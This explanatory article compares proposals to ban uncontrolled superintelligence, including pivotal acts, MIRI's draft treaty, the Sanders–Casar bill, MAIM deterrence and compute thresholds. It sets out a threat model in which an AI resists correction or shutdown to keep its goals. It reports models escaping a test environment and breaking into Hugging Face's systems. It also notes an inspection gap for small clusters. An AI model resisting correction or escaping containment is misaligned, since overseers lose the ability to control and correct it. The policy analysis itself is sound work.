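# The ban on uncontrolled superintelligence in proposals for a stable world after AGI

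## The proposals and the parts of a ban

Researchers, officials and politicians have published plans, known as stabilization proposals, for preventing global catastrophe once artificial intelligence matches or exceeds human ability. Some rely on treaties between governments, some on threats between rival states, and some on a single decisive action by whoever builds the most powerful AI first. The proposals differ on most points, but a ban on building superhuman AI that nobody controls seems to recur.

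### AGI, superintelligence and training compute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work about as well as a skilled human. Superintelligence is AI that is "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", in the words of *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security. Both definitions require breadth, so a chess program that can beat every living player but do nothing else meets neither. The boundaries of both terms are unsettled, and bills and treaties, which often use ASI for artificial superintelligence, set different thresholds.

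Developers make a modern AI model by training it: a program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs fit a large body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 317 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, while ten thousand such chips would need less than twelve days. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, estimates in its *Summary* of a draft treaty on superintelligence that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4. Training on that scale takes a building full of chips, which inspectors can find and count. This is a large part of the reason so many proposed rules refer to compute, although a model's abilities can't be judged from the number of operations alone.

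People fear a superhuman AI outside human control because developers cannot yet specify exactly what goals a model should have, or check that the finished model has them. A system with the wrong goals would have a reason to resist correction, since it could not achieve those goals if it were switched off. People can usually deal with such a system while they are more capable than it is. They might fail against one that is far better than they are at planning, persuasion and hacking, and they might not get a second attempt.

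How likely this is remains a matter of judgment, and estimates differ widely. MIRI holds that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. There is some evidence that developers can lose control of existing systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Those models were not superintelligent and the damage was limited, so the episode is evidence about how reliable containment is, but little evidence about the risk of extinction.

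Some people who take the danger seriously still reject a ban. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". In remarks quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he says that authoritarian states must not develop the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He wants to slow development instead.

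### Five families of proposals

A pivotal act is an action, usually taken with powerful AI, that decisively improves the odds of survival. The idea comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend. The representative text is *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of that field. Whoever first builds a sufficiently capable AI would use it to stop others from building uncontrolled superintelligence. In one example, the operators of a limited AGI, built only to carry out set tasks, use it to prevent the origin of all hostile superintelligences. In the good case, the prevention is temporary and the collateral damage acceptable. The idea does not require a treaty or anyone else's consent. Other examples in the entry, such as raising human intelligence far above its present limits, would not directly stop anyone.

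Some proposals rely on governments to enforce the ban through treaties or national laws. A representative example is the draft treaty that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries would join later. The signatories would limit training compute, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities, restrict some lines of research and admit inspectors. MIRI lists sanctions and, as a last resort, narrowly targeted cyber or military action against any state or group that tried to build superintelligence anyway.

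A national ban works through ordinary criminal and corporate law. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in September 2026 to ban superintelligence permanently and temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes enforcement by a new federal agency, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January 2027. A British bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted and Alex Sobel MP introduced, also in September 2026, is no closer to passing. According to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers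 want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026), more than 70 members of the House of Commons and the House of Lords asked the prime minister to support it, and the government answered that it was not the right approach.

Deterrence relies on neither the treaty nor the statute. A representative proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who co-founded the data company Scale AI and now leads AI at Meta. Under their scheme, each state threatens to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to physical strikes on datacenters. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the leading AI powers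 are already in this position, because sabotage is fairly easy and no state can risk letting a rival succeed. To keep the threats from leading to war, they propose agreed escalation steps and more openness about datacenters.

Existential security is a condition in which the risk of permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. The philosopher Toby Ord set out the idea in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival, including AI. This family of proposals is harder to classify than the others because it specifies a goal but leaves open much of how to reach it. Humanity as a whole would prevent uncontrolled superintelligence, acting through governments and international institutions. It would first get past the immediate dangers and then build safeguards that last for generations. A treaty could be one of those safeguards, though in principle several other measures could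 also serve.

Other proposals rely on defensive technology. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) for speeding up technologies that protect people relative to those that help an attacker. His examples include better protection against pandemics and software that is harder to hack. Engineers, companies and their funders do most of this work, and the resulting technologies mainly stop attacks, whoever or whatever launches them. The need to forbid anyone from building anything is much less obvious here than with a treaty.

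### The five parts

Plans this different are easier to compare if we split a ban into its parts. Any ban has a banned object, a forbidden act, bound parties, exemptions and a lifting condition, even if its drafters leave one of them blank. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, illustrates these parts, and MIRI modeled Article I of the AI treaty on the NPT's first article. The details below follow the text published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

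The banned object is the system, activity or project that must not exist or happen. In the NPT it is "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". The drafters defined neither phrase and had little need to, because five states had already exploded such devices and any expert could recognise one. There is no agreed example of superintelligence, so drafters have to describe what they expect it to be. A regulator would then have to decide when improvement across a broad range of abilities has gone too far. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* raises this difficulty about the American bill.

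The NPT also covers the materials used to make a bomb. Under Article III, states without nuclear weapons accept international inspection of their fissionable material, chiefly uranium and plutonium, whether or not anyone suspects a weapon. AI rules often use training compute in a similar way, as a proxy, meaning something measurable that a rule restricts in place of the danger itself. The British bill has a wider category of precursors, which Mondaq describes as resources or inputs that developers could use to build superintelligence. What a ban covers therefore depends on both its object and whatever it restricts on the way to that object.

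A ban also has to specify which acts it forbids. For AI the candidates are research, training, deployment (putting a finished system to use) and possession, which could mean just keeping a copy of the model on a disk. The NPT forbids different acts to different states. States with nuclear weapons promise not to transfer them to anyone or help other states make them, while states without them promise not to receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire them. The treaty does not forbid research as such, and it allows the five states that already had nuclear weapons to keep them, subject to a promise in Article VI to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

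Which acts a ban forbids matters more for AI than it did for bombs, because a bomb in storage does nothing, whereas a model can do harm before its developer releases it. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face from inside a test, and a law that forbade only the public release of dangerous systems would not have covered that. A law that also covered research would address the danger earlier, but it would restrict much harmless work and be harder to enforce. MIRI's draft treaty forbids both development and deployment and restricts some research. Sanders and Casar's proposal also forbids development and deployment, and the agency it would create would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that came to exist, which in effect rules out possession.

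The proposals differ in whom they bind. The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and it prohibits every other member from having nuclear weapons. It binds only states that join, and India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, never did. The American bill, as a national law, covers every "person or entity" within its reach, whether or not they agree to it, but nobody in a laboratory abroad. MIRI's draft binds states, which must then restrain the companies and individuals on their territory, and its provision for sanctions and force is aimed partly at states that stay outside. Deterrence has no members and restrains only states that expect retaliation. A pivotal act would constrain everyone except, perhaps, the people who carry it out.

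Unlike a rule about which parties are bound, an exemption permits an activity no matter who performs it. Article IV of the NPT protects every member's "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and Article V promises states without nuclear weapons a share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. The drafters presumably had to offer such benefits to countries that were giving up a weapon others kept. The comparable clause in the AI treaty protects narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation, and the treaty's technical body may authorise certain specialised training runs. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti similarly promises that other AI development, for defence and for economic competitiveness, would continue under the bill that ControlAI, which he founded, has shown to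 members of Congress.

The lifting condition is what must be true before a ban may end. The NPT contains almost nothing on this. Its drafters provided for a conference after twenty-five years to decide how long the treaty should run, and on 11 May 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. They named no circumstances in which the prohibition would lapse. A member may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests", as North Korea said it was doing in 2003, but the ban continues for everyone else. An AI treaty needs to address both withdrawal and lifting.

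Some AI proposals state a condition for lifting the ban. An open letter of October 2025, whose signatories included Hinton and his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, asked for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The wording appears in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a guide to a separate American bill. The law proposed by Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence permanently but pause other advanced AI only until the new department is fully staffed and has issued its safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

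Two plans can use the same word for what they ban and still differ in every other part of the ban. One might forbid a training run anywhere on Earth until scientists agree that it is safe, while another might forbid only a rival's project, and only while it belongs to a rival. The five families may therefore not all forbid the same thing.

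## Two meanings of "uncontrolled"

Some of that difference comes from the word "uncontrolled", which covers two separate problems. An AI is uncontrolled in a technical sense when no human, including its makers, can change its goals or stop it once it has a reason to resist. A project is uncontrolled in a political sense when outsiders, such as other states, cannot see what it is building or halt it. Either problem can occur without the other. A government could fully control a superintelligence that it had built in secret, and inspectors from every country could observe the launch of a system that nobody could later shut down.

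A ban on uncorrectable AI prohibits a type of machine, whoever owns it. A ban on unchecked projects is about the owner, and might apply to a machine that works exactly as its makers intended. The literature on pivotal acts is mostly about the machine and MAIM is mostly about the owner, although Hendrycks and colleagues fear both uncorrectable AI and unchecked projects.

### An AI that no human can correct

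Arbital defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The long time span is meant to discourage people from stretching the phrase, which Arbital treats as a guarded term because researchers who want funding have a motive to call their own work pivotal. Curing cancer does not qualify, and neither does making a billion dollars on the stock market, since laboratories would go on building more capable AI as before. Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, the red ones good and the black ones fatal. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, but one that only slows the dealing by 1% is not.

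Researchers at first used "pivotal" for any event of astronomical importance, including an AI killing everyone. They then found that they had no word for only the events that lead to a good outcome. By late 2021, according to Arbital, they used "pivotal act" only for good events that secure such an outcome or make it far more likely. Anyone who calls a plan a pivotal act in the newer sense therefore assumes that it would go well, which is often disputed.

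Some pivotal acts don't involve a ban. In another of Arbital's examples, an AI copies fifty human researchers into software and runs them ten thousand times faster, which gives them decades or centuries to work on alignment. The need to stop people comes from a further argument, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made to the AI researcher Richard Ngo in a September 2021 discussion of how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky later asked readers not to present any single point from the discussion as his main one.

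Yudkowsky began from a hopeful case, in which only a few actors have AGI and all of them have the sense not to scale it up to a lethal level. He expected that period to last between three months and two years. After it, too many groups would have code that could destroy the world if someone raised its intelligence far enough, and the restraint of the first few would no longer protect anyone. He argued that someone would therefore have to do something decisive before the period ended, and would have to use their AGI to do it. If people could do it unaided, they could do it now, and he knew of no such act.

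The argument depends on the assumptions that later builders will eventually produce something lethal and that the first AGI could not protect people in a gentler way, such as by strengthening their defences or helping governments police their own companies. Someone who thinks a safe AGI could hold off a hostile one that arrives a year later has no reason to accept the conclusion.

Yudkowsky's example of a sufficient act is to build microscopic machines that copy themselves, release them into the open air and use them only to melt every GPU, the type of chip on which developers train and run most advanced AI. He uses "melt all GPUs" to illustrate how powerful a sufficient act would have to be and how far it would lie outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people in politics are willing to discuss. He did not propose it as a plan. The machines would meet so many complications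 in the open world that making them safe would take an enormous amount of alignment work, and he told Ngo that some other act would be easier. He had a different act in mind, also outside the Overton window, but did not name it, so readers can judge the scale of what he thinks necessary but not whether his actual plan would work.

Ngo suggested a milder use of AGI, having it make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that this was more dangerous than engineering tiny machines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. In a later essay, *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that anything weak enough to be harmless is too weak to prevent another AGI from destroying the world a year later. He gave the example of using a chatbot to improve public debate, which would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory or an open-source group that came after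 it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch quotes the passage in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022).

In this sense, the ban covers any AI that would turn on people, whether a company, an army or a university built it. The example is much broader because it destroys GPUs, which would make it very hard to train any superintelligence, hostile or friendly, and would also stop a good deal of harmless software from working. The chips serve as a proxy for the banned AI, presumably because no one can yet tell which projects will end in a system that people can correct.

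### One actor or many

Critch shares most of Yudkowsky's premises. He accepts that AGI could kill everyone, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system eventually. But he objects to a laboratory planning to stop the others by itself. He argues that once rivals learn a laboratory intends to destroy their chips, they will fear that it may wreck the world by mistake and rush to carry out their own version of the plan first. The laboratory would also have to hire people willing to break property law and cross state borders, and its chief executive would have to worry that one of them might steal a copy of the AGI and use it against the company.

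These harms begin when the intention forms, years before anyone acts on it. Critch also thinks the usual argument is missing a step. A laboratory nearing AGI will have startling systems that it could show to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation, so the laboratory would not have to do everything by force at the last minute.

Critch's alternative aims for the same outcome but divides the work among many institutions. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices is ready to use an electromagnetic pulse to disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if a single institution imposed it on the world, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it.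 He thinks a process is safer because it changes the world piece by piece, and easier because it causes less alarm. He does not predict that humanity will solve the coordination problems involved.

In a reply under the essay, Yudkowsky asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use on countries that refused to take part. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that nobody could tell whether Critch's plan was less frightening until it was less vague. Another commenter asked what would happen if the network were in the United States and the suspected AI in China or Russia. These are good questions about the example, since enforcement does not become gentle just because many institutions share in it. But they mostly don't address the point about incentives, because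 a laboratory can frighten its rivals with a plan that it never carries out.

Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, responded to a related objection, that a few people should not have so much power over everybody's future. He agreed that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better, but he didn't see one, so preventing the catastrophe would fall to whoever happened to be in a position to do it. He thought that group should end the immediate danger and then hand the larger questions to a process that allows for moral progress, rather than impose its own values on the future. He was reassured that the alignment researchers he knew already wanted this.

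Other defenders of pivotal acts say they disagree with Critch because they are more pessimistic about persuading governments, not because they have made a logical error. They argue that assigning the task to the United Nations is useless if nobody can make it care.

Soares's answer depends on the goodwill of people whom the rest of the world did not choose and could not stop. A foreign government would have no particular reason to trust that goodwill, and Critch's worry about rivals remains.

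Since then the pessimists have partly changed course. As MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI and said its members should be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike. MIRI wrote in its 2024 strategy update that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that ChatGPT seemed to have made many groups more willing to discuss the danger. The pessimists still want to prevent AI that nobody can correct, but they now want states to enforce the ban. This is closer to Critch's view of who should act, though he hoped for a calmer process.

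### A project that no outsider can check

Hendrycks and colleagues consider the same race from the position of a state that is losing it. If the leader loses control of its AI, everyone may die. If the leader keeps control and the AI is powerful enough, the leader can dominate everyone else. Both outcomes threaten the losing state's survival, so it has a reason to disable the leader's project without waiting to learn which will happen.

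*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterring "destabilizing" AI projects, roughly those that could give a state a strategic monopoly, an advantage so large that rivals could not resist it. Its main example is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over the research that produces better AI. A datacenter that only runs consumer services does not count, and the paper proposes that states share enough information that nobody attacks one by mistake.

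Under this scheme, a superintelligence that ignored its owners would endanger every state, and one state could use even an obedient superintelligence as a weapon against the others. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than other states could counter them, and might even neutralise its rivals' nuclear deterrent. It adds that an American promise to use such a system only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

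In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, the policy analyst Oscar Delaney considers one way the leading state might make a promise that others would believe. The United States might write into its AI's specification that the system must never help to overthrow a foreign government, and that it must block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. Delaney thinks the US government may not want to constrain itself so tightly. It is also hard to see what would hold it to the promise once foreign pressure no longer worked.

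An obedient superintelligence might not be so threatening. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Delaney question whether one state could get decisively ahead when the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. In a later review, Delaney adds that nuclear weapons are hard to neutralise, because states can cut their command systems off from outside networks, and that even a thorough attack might leave dozens of warheads to fire back. A dominant America might also decide that crushing China was not worth it.

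Delaney roughly estimates the probability of each step in the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if America alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that America would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The estimates are one analyst's guesses, and they are not quite independent, since he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected America to hit back. Still, 25% is much lower than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest when they call MAIM the default.

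The threatened response escalates from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. Each step before the last gives the rival a warning and a chance to stop. The nuclear comparison is loose here because nuclear retaliation follows an attack, while a state under MAIM acts before its rival has finished building its AI.

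To make this less dangerous, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to build datacenters far from cities, leave them open to sabotage, and accept inspection. They also mention joint off-switches. These measures show that control, in this scheme, means other states can both inspect a project and stop it. Inspection alone would not be enough, because if a state bid openly for dominance, its rivals would only see the danger sooner.

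### Whether anyone could see the trigger

A threat of this sort needs a red line, a point beyond which the rival can expect an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, which gives its author's view and not necessarily the whole institute's, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The first three concern the line itself. The rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and the state making the threat must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The other four concern whether the threat is believable and whether it would harm the rival enough to deter it.

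The MIRI essay argues that MAIM has serious problems with its red line. A line at fully automated AI research would come so late that a state might have almost no time to react. A rival could also approach it in small steps, none of them worth a war, because AI already speeds up AI research and each new model speeds it up a little more. Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that would make such research possible, has other problems. A model that improves at ordinary programming probably improves at AI research too, and developers have failed to predict how good their next model would be at finding software flaws. A model's abilities can also grow considerably after training. A foreign government would have to track these changes largely through spies.

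Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspection. This is also circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't see, and it may be unable to see that activity until the inspectors arrive. According to the MIRI essay, the only alternative may be to threaten assets with no clear link to dangerous AI, which is close to blackmail.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), researchers at the American policy institute RAND, warned in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state with poor intelligence about a rival's progress might attack too early. They called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and argued that it might not deter anyone, since a state that gives up its program for fear of attack loses about as much as one that carries on and is attacked. A guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence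 Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argued that progress is harder to observe than Hendrycks and colleagues admit.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a red line, the recursion, and that most projections have it taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said exactly how destructive, yet no one has taken down the American power grid. Courts also enforce laws that depend on vague words like "reasonable". States could clarify their limits by talking, and if talk failed, a rival would learn from the mildest forms of sabotage that it had gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja do concede that a threshold like "AGI" would mean too little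 to work.

This answers the charge of vagueness better than the charge that nobody can see the trigger. Everyone knows when a power grid fails, even if the line was uncertain beforehand, but a training run that goes surprisingly well may be known only to the people running it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that spying can start the process and inspection can improve it later. That may be true, but a mistaken attack is most likely in the early period. They argue more convincingly that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Rivals would still be afraid and able to sabotage each other even if nobody had proposed it.

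It is also unclear how much sabotage could achieve. The MIRI essay notes that developers can restore an earlier saved version of a model after an attack, and that in tabletop exercises with players representing the United States and China, sabotage slowed both sides' projects without halting either. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM need not prevent superintelligence to be useful, because even a determined rival would have to spend money on protection and might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. That is a reasonable defence of the policy, but it makes the prohibition weaker, since a treaty that only slowed its violators would have failed.

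The MIRI essay proposes moving the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in datacenters, which are easier to monitor, though this would delay some of AI's benefits. The rule would then restrict hardware, as melting the GPUs would, rather than forbid a bid for dominance. Two of the RAND authors have proposed other approaches. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the AI ecosystem resilient enough to discourage conflict without disrupting American progress.

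### An obedient superintelligence owned by one government

Suppose a government builds a superintelligence that does exactly what its officials tell it. The machine is not hostile, so it is not what the act in Arbital's example is meant to prevent. On Yudkowsky's argument, the first builder needs an AI that reliably carries out its task, and the urgent question is whether the government uses it in time. Soares would object if officials used it to impose their values on the whole future, but his objection would be to how they used the machine. A second government that built such a machine a year later might still lose it, because melting every GPU would also destroy those running obedient AIs.

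MAIM forbids this superintelligence more clearly than anything else. Rivals would try to disable the project before it was finished, and evidence that the system obeyed would probably not reassure them.

MIRI's draft treaty and, within American borders, the bill by Sanders and Casar would forbid the government's system for a different reason, because they prohibit superintelligence as such. Under the open letter of October 2025, the government would still need strong public support even if it convinced scientists that its system was safe and controllable. Existential security is harder to apply. It would rule out the system if one government's lasting dominance amounted to a permanent catastrophe, as a worldwide tyranny surely would, but the system's existence alone does not establish that such a catastrophe would follow. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy and the defensive technology that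 Buterin favours are meant to make such a system less dangerous to others, and would not in themselves forbid anyone to build it.

### An uncorrectable one built by everyone

Now suppose that the United States, China and most other countries set up a joint laboratory by treaty. Inspectors have full access and member countries vote on each stage, but the engineers still produce a superintelligence that no one can correct. They would probably do so by mistake, because they overestimated their safeguards.

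Yudkowsky's argument counts as strongly against this machine as against one from a private company, because its makers' legal standing would not affect what it does. MIRI's treaty also forbids it, and it is incompatible with existential security. The American bill would again apply only in the United States. The open letter would forbid the machine unless scientists broadly agreed that it was safe, but here they might agree and be wrong. Critch's network of devices could in principle shut it down, but the states operating the devices would also be running the laboratory, so they would have to recognise their own project as the rogue.

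The answer is least certain under MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even a state's allies would have good reason to fear a loss of control, so rivals who became partners would still have a motive for sabotage. But a joint project removes the fear that one member will dominate the rest, and its members would include most of the states capable of an attack. A country left out might still attack, or a member might quit in alarm. If neither happened, only the members' own caution could stop the project under MAIM. Delaney describes the best outcome under MAIM as the United States and China raising their capabilities together, slowly and safely, under continued threat of sabotage. The threat can make them advance together and perhaps slowly, but safety depends on the engineers getting it right.

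## Defining the banned thing by computing power

Inspectors enforcing a ban on any kind of uncontrolled AI need a test they can apply before anyone builds it. The ban has failed once engineers have finished a model that nobody can correct, or once a rival's project has pulled far ahead. Treaty drafters usually restrict training compute, partly because a developer can calculate it in advance.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full text of MIRI's draft treaty, limits training by compute. Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit it by what the finished model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A numerical limit also avoids arguments about wording. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests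 at 150 kilotons, so they didn't have to agree on which warheads were too destructive.

### Counting operations before a model exists

A common rule of thumb is that training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments that make up the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to change the parameter to improve future predictions.

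The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on about 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. The product 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations. Scher and colleagues estimate 3 × 10²⁴ for the same model.

The rule also gives the most training data a company can use under a given limit. Under a limit of 10²⁴ operations, a company can train a model with 100 billion parameters on at most about 1.7 trillion tokens. The company chooses the model's size and the amount of data before training starts, so a regulator can ask for both numbers then.

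Inspectors would also have few places to look for the chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and colleagues note that China has a growing supply chain of its own, but still think governments could track new chips from the factory to the datacenter.

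### The limits on training

Article IV of the MIRI draft bars members from carrying out any training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP or letting anyone in their territory do so. Members must also presume that anyone who trains beyond the draft's limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so a government would not have to prove what the developer intended or what the model would have become.

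Companies have already trained models above this limit. DeepSeek-V3 used about three times as much computation, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B used about five times as much, or 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They set the limit where they expect models trained with 2025 algorithms to be harmless, with some room for better algorithms. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what its members already had, and forced them to scrap dozens of large warships.

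The limit is lower, at 10²³, for post-training, which is any training after a model's first, general round. The draft also counts any further work on a model that existed before the agreement took effect as post-training. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴. Developers have released many of these for anyone to download, so governments could not recall them, but the drafters think governments could still prevent large changes to them.

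Between 10²² operations and the prohibited levels, developers may train under supervision. They must report the run beforehand, hand over the training code, estimate the number of operations and give supervised access to all the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing before training starts. They check that the code uses only techniques on the draft's approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist. The coalition's technical body can ask for copies of the model during training, and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

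This supervision covers a gap in the post-training rule, which limits each run but not the total. A developer planning many runs just under 10²³ would need the inspectors' consent for each one.

Anyone may train a model using fewer than 10²² operations without telling the coalition. Sixteen H100s, Nvidia chips that are common in AI datacenters, would take about a week to reach that limit, so a hobbyist is unlikely to exceed it by accident. Scher and colleagues say that models of this size have appeared harmless so far.

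### The chips that members must declare

Inspectors can't enforce these limits if a developer trains in a building they don't know about. Article V therefore requires members to declare every cluster of chips with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members have 120 days to find these clusters and bring them into monitored facilities, and they must then update their register at least every 90 days. Large datacenters can stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

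Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they share a workload over a network. Three standard servers with eight H100s each, in the same building, would therefore exceed the threshold of sixteen H100s, while two would only reach it.

The drafters chose sixteen partly because a cluster of that size is too slow to train a forbidden model in a practical time. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of that capacity, sixteen of them do 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and would take about 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years, to reach the legal limit of 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues get two years by assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, and 50% of capacity. The draft counts each 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a developer using 8-bit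 arithmetic would reach the limit sooner but would not be allowed more operations.

Both figures are for training a new model. The post-training limit is ten times lower, and on the drafters' assumptions the same sixteen chips would reach it in about 73 days. Someone who had downloaded a strong model could therefore break the post-training rule on hardware that nobody has to declare. Article V forbids using small clusters this way, but inspectors would have no routine way to notice.

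Requiring members to declare still smaller clusters would help, but these are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that datacenters with 100,000 chips are easy to locate and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Still, they suggest the technical body might eventually have to lower the threshold to eight chips.

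Inspectors would check what the chips at declared sites are doing. With 2025 algorithms, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one (inference). Slow cables could therefore prevent a datacenter from training new models while still letting it run existing ones. If inspectors still lacked enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

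### The limits on research

Researchers keep finding ways to get more from each operation, so Article VIII restricts some of their work. It covers training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its abilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed. It also covers methods for training outside monitored facilities, advances in making AI chips, and faster or more efficient chip designs. More efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a datacenter easier to hide.

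The technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Members must monitor controlled research. They must prevent banned research and may not fund, teach or publish it. Work on narrow applications is exempt only if it doesn't advance general abilities.

### Who can change the numbers

The head of the technical body can immediately change the compute limits, the cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. To last beyond thirty days, the change needs the approval of an Executive Council. The council would begin with only the United States and China as members, and either can veto the change. Scher and colleagues say they kept the council small so that few governments would have to agree before the rules could change.

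### Other drafts with similar numbers

The limit of 10²⁴ is older than the MIRI agreement. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed it as a "Moratorium Threshold", with a "Danger Threshold" at 10²¹. Developers between the two would have to follow safety rules such as risk assessments and outside audits. Miotti called the thresholds imperfect proxies and wanted governments to review them at least once a year. As a second safeguard, his treaty would also ban AGI and superintelligence outright, regardless of how much compute they used.

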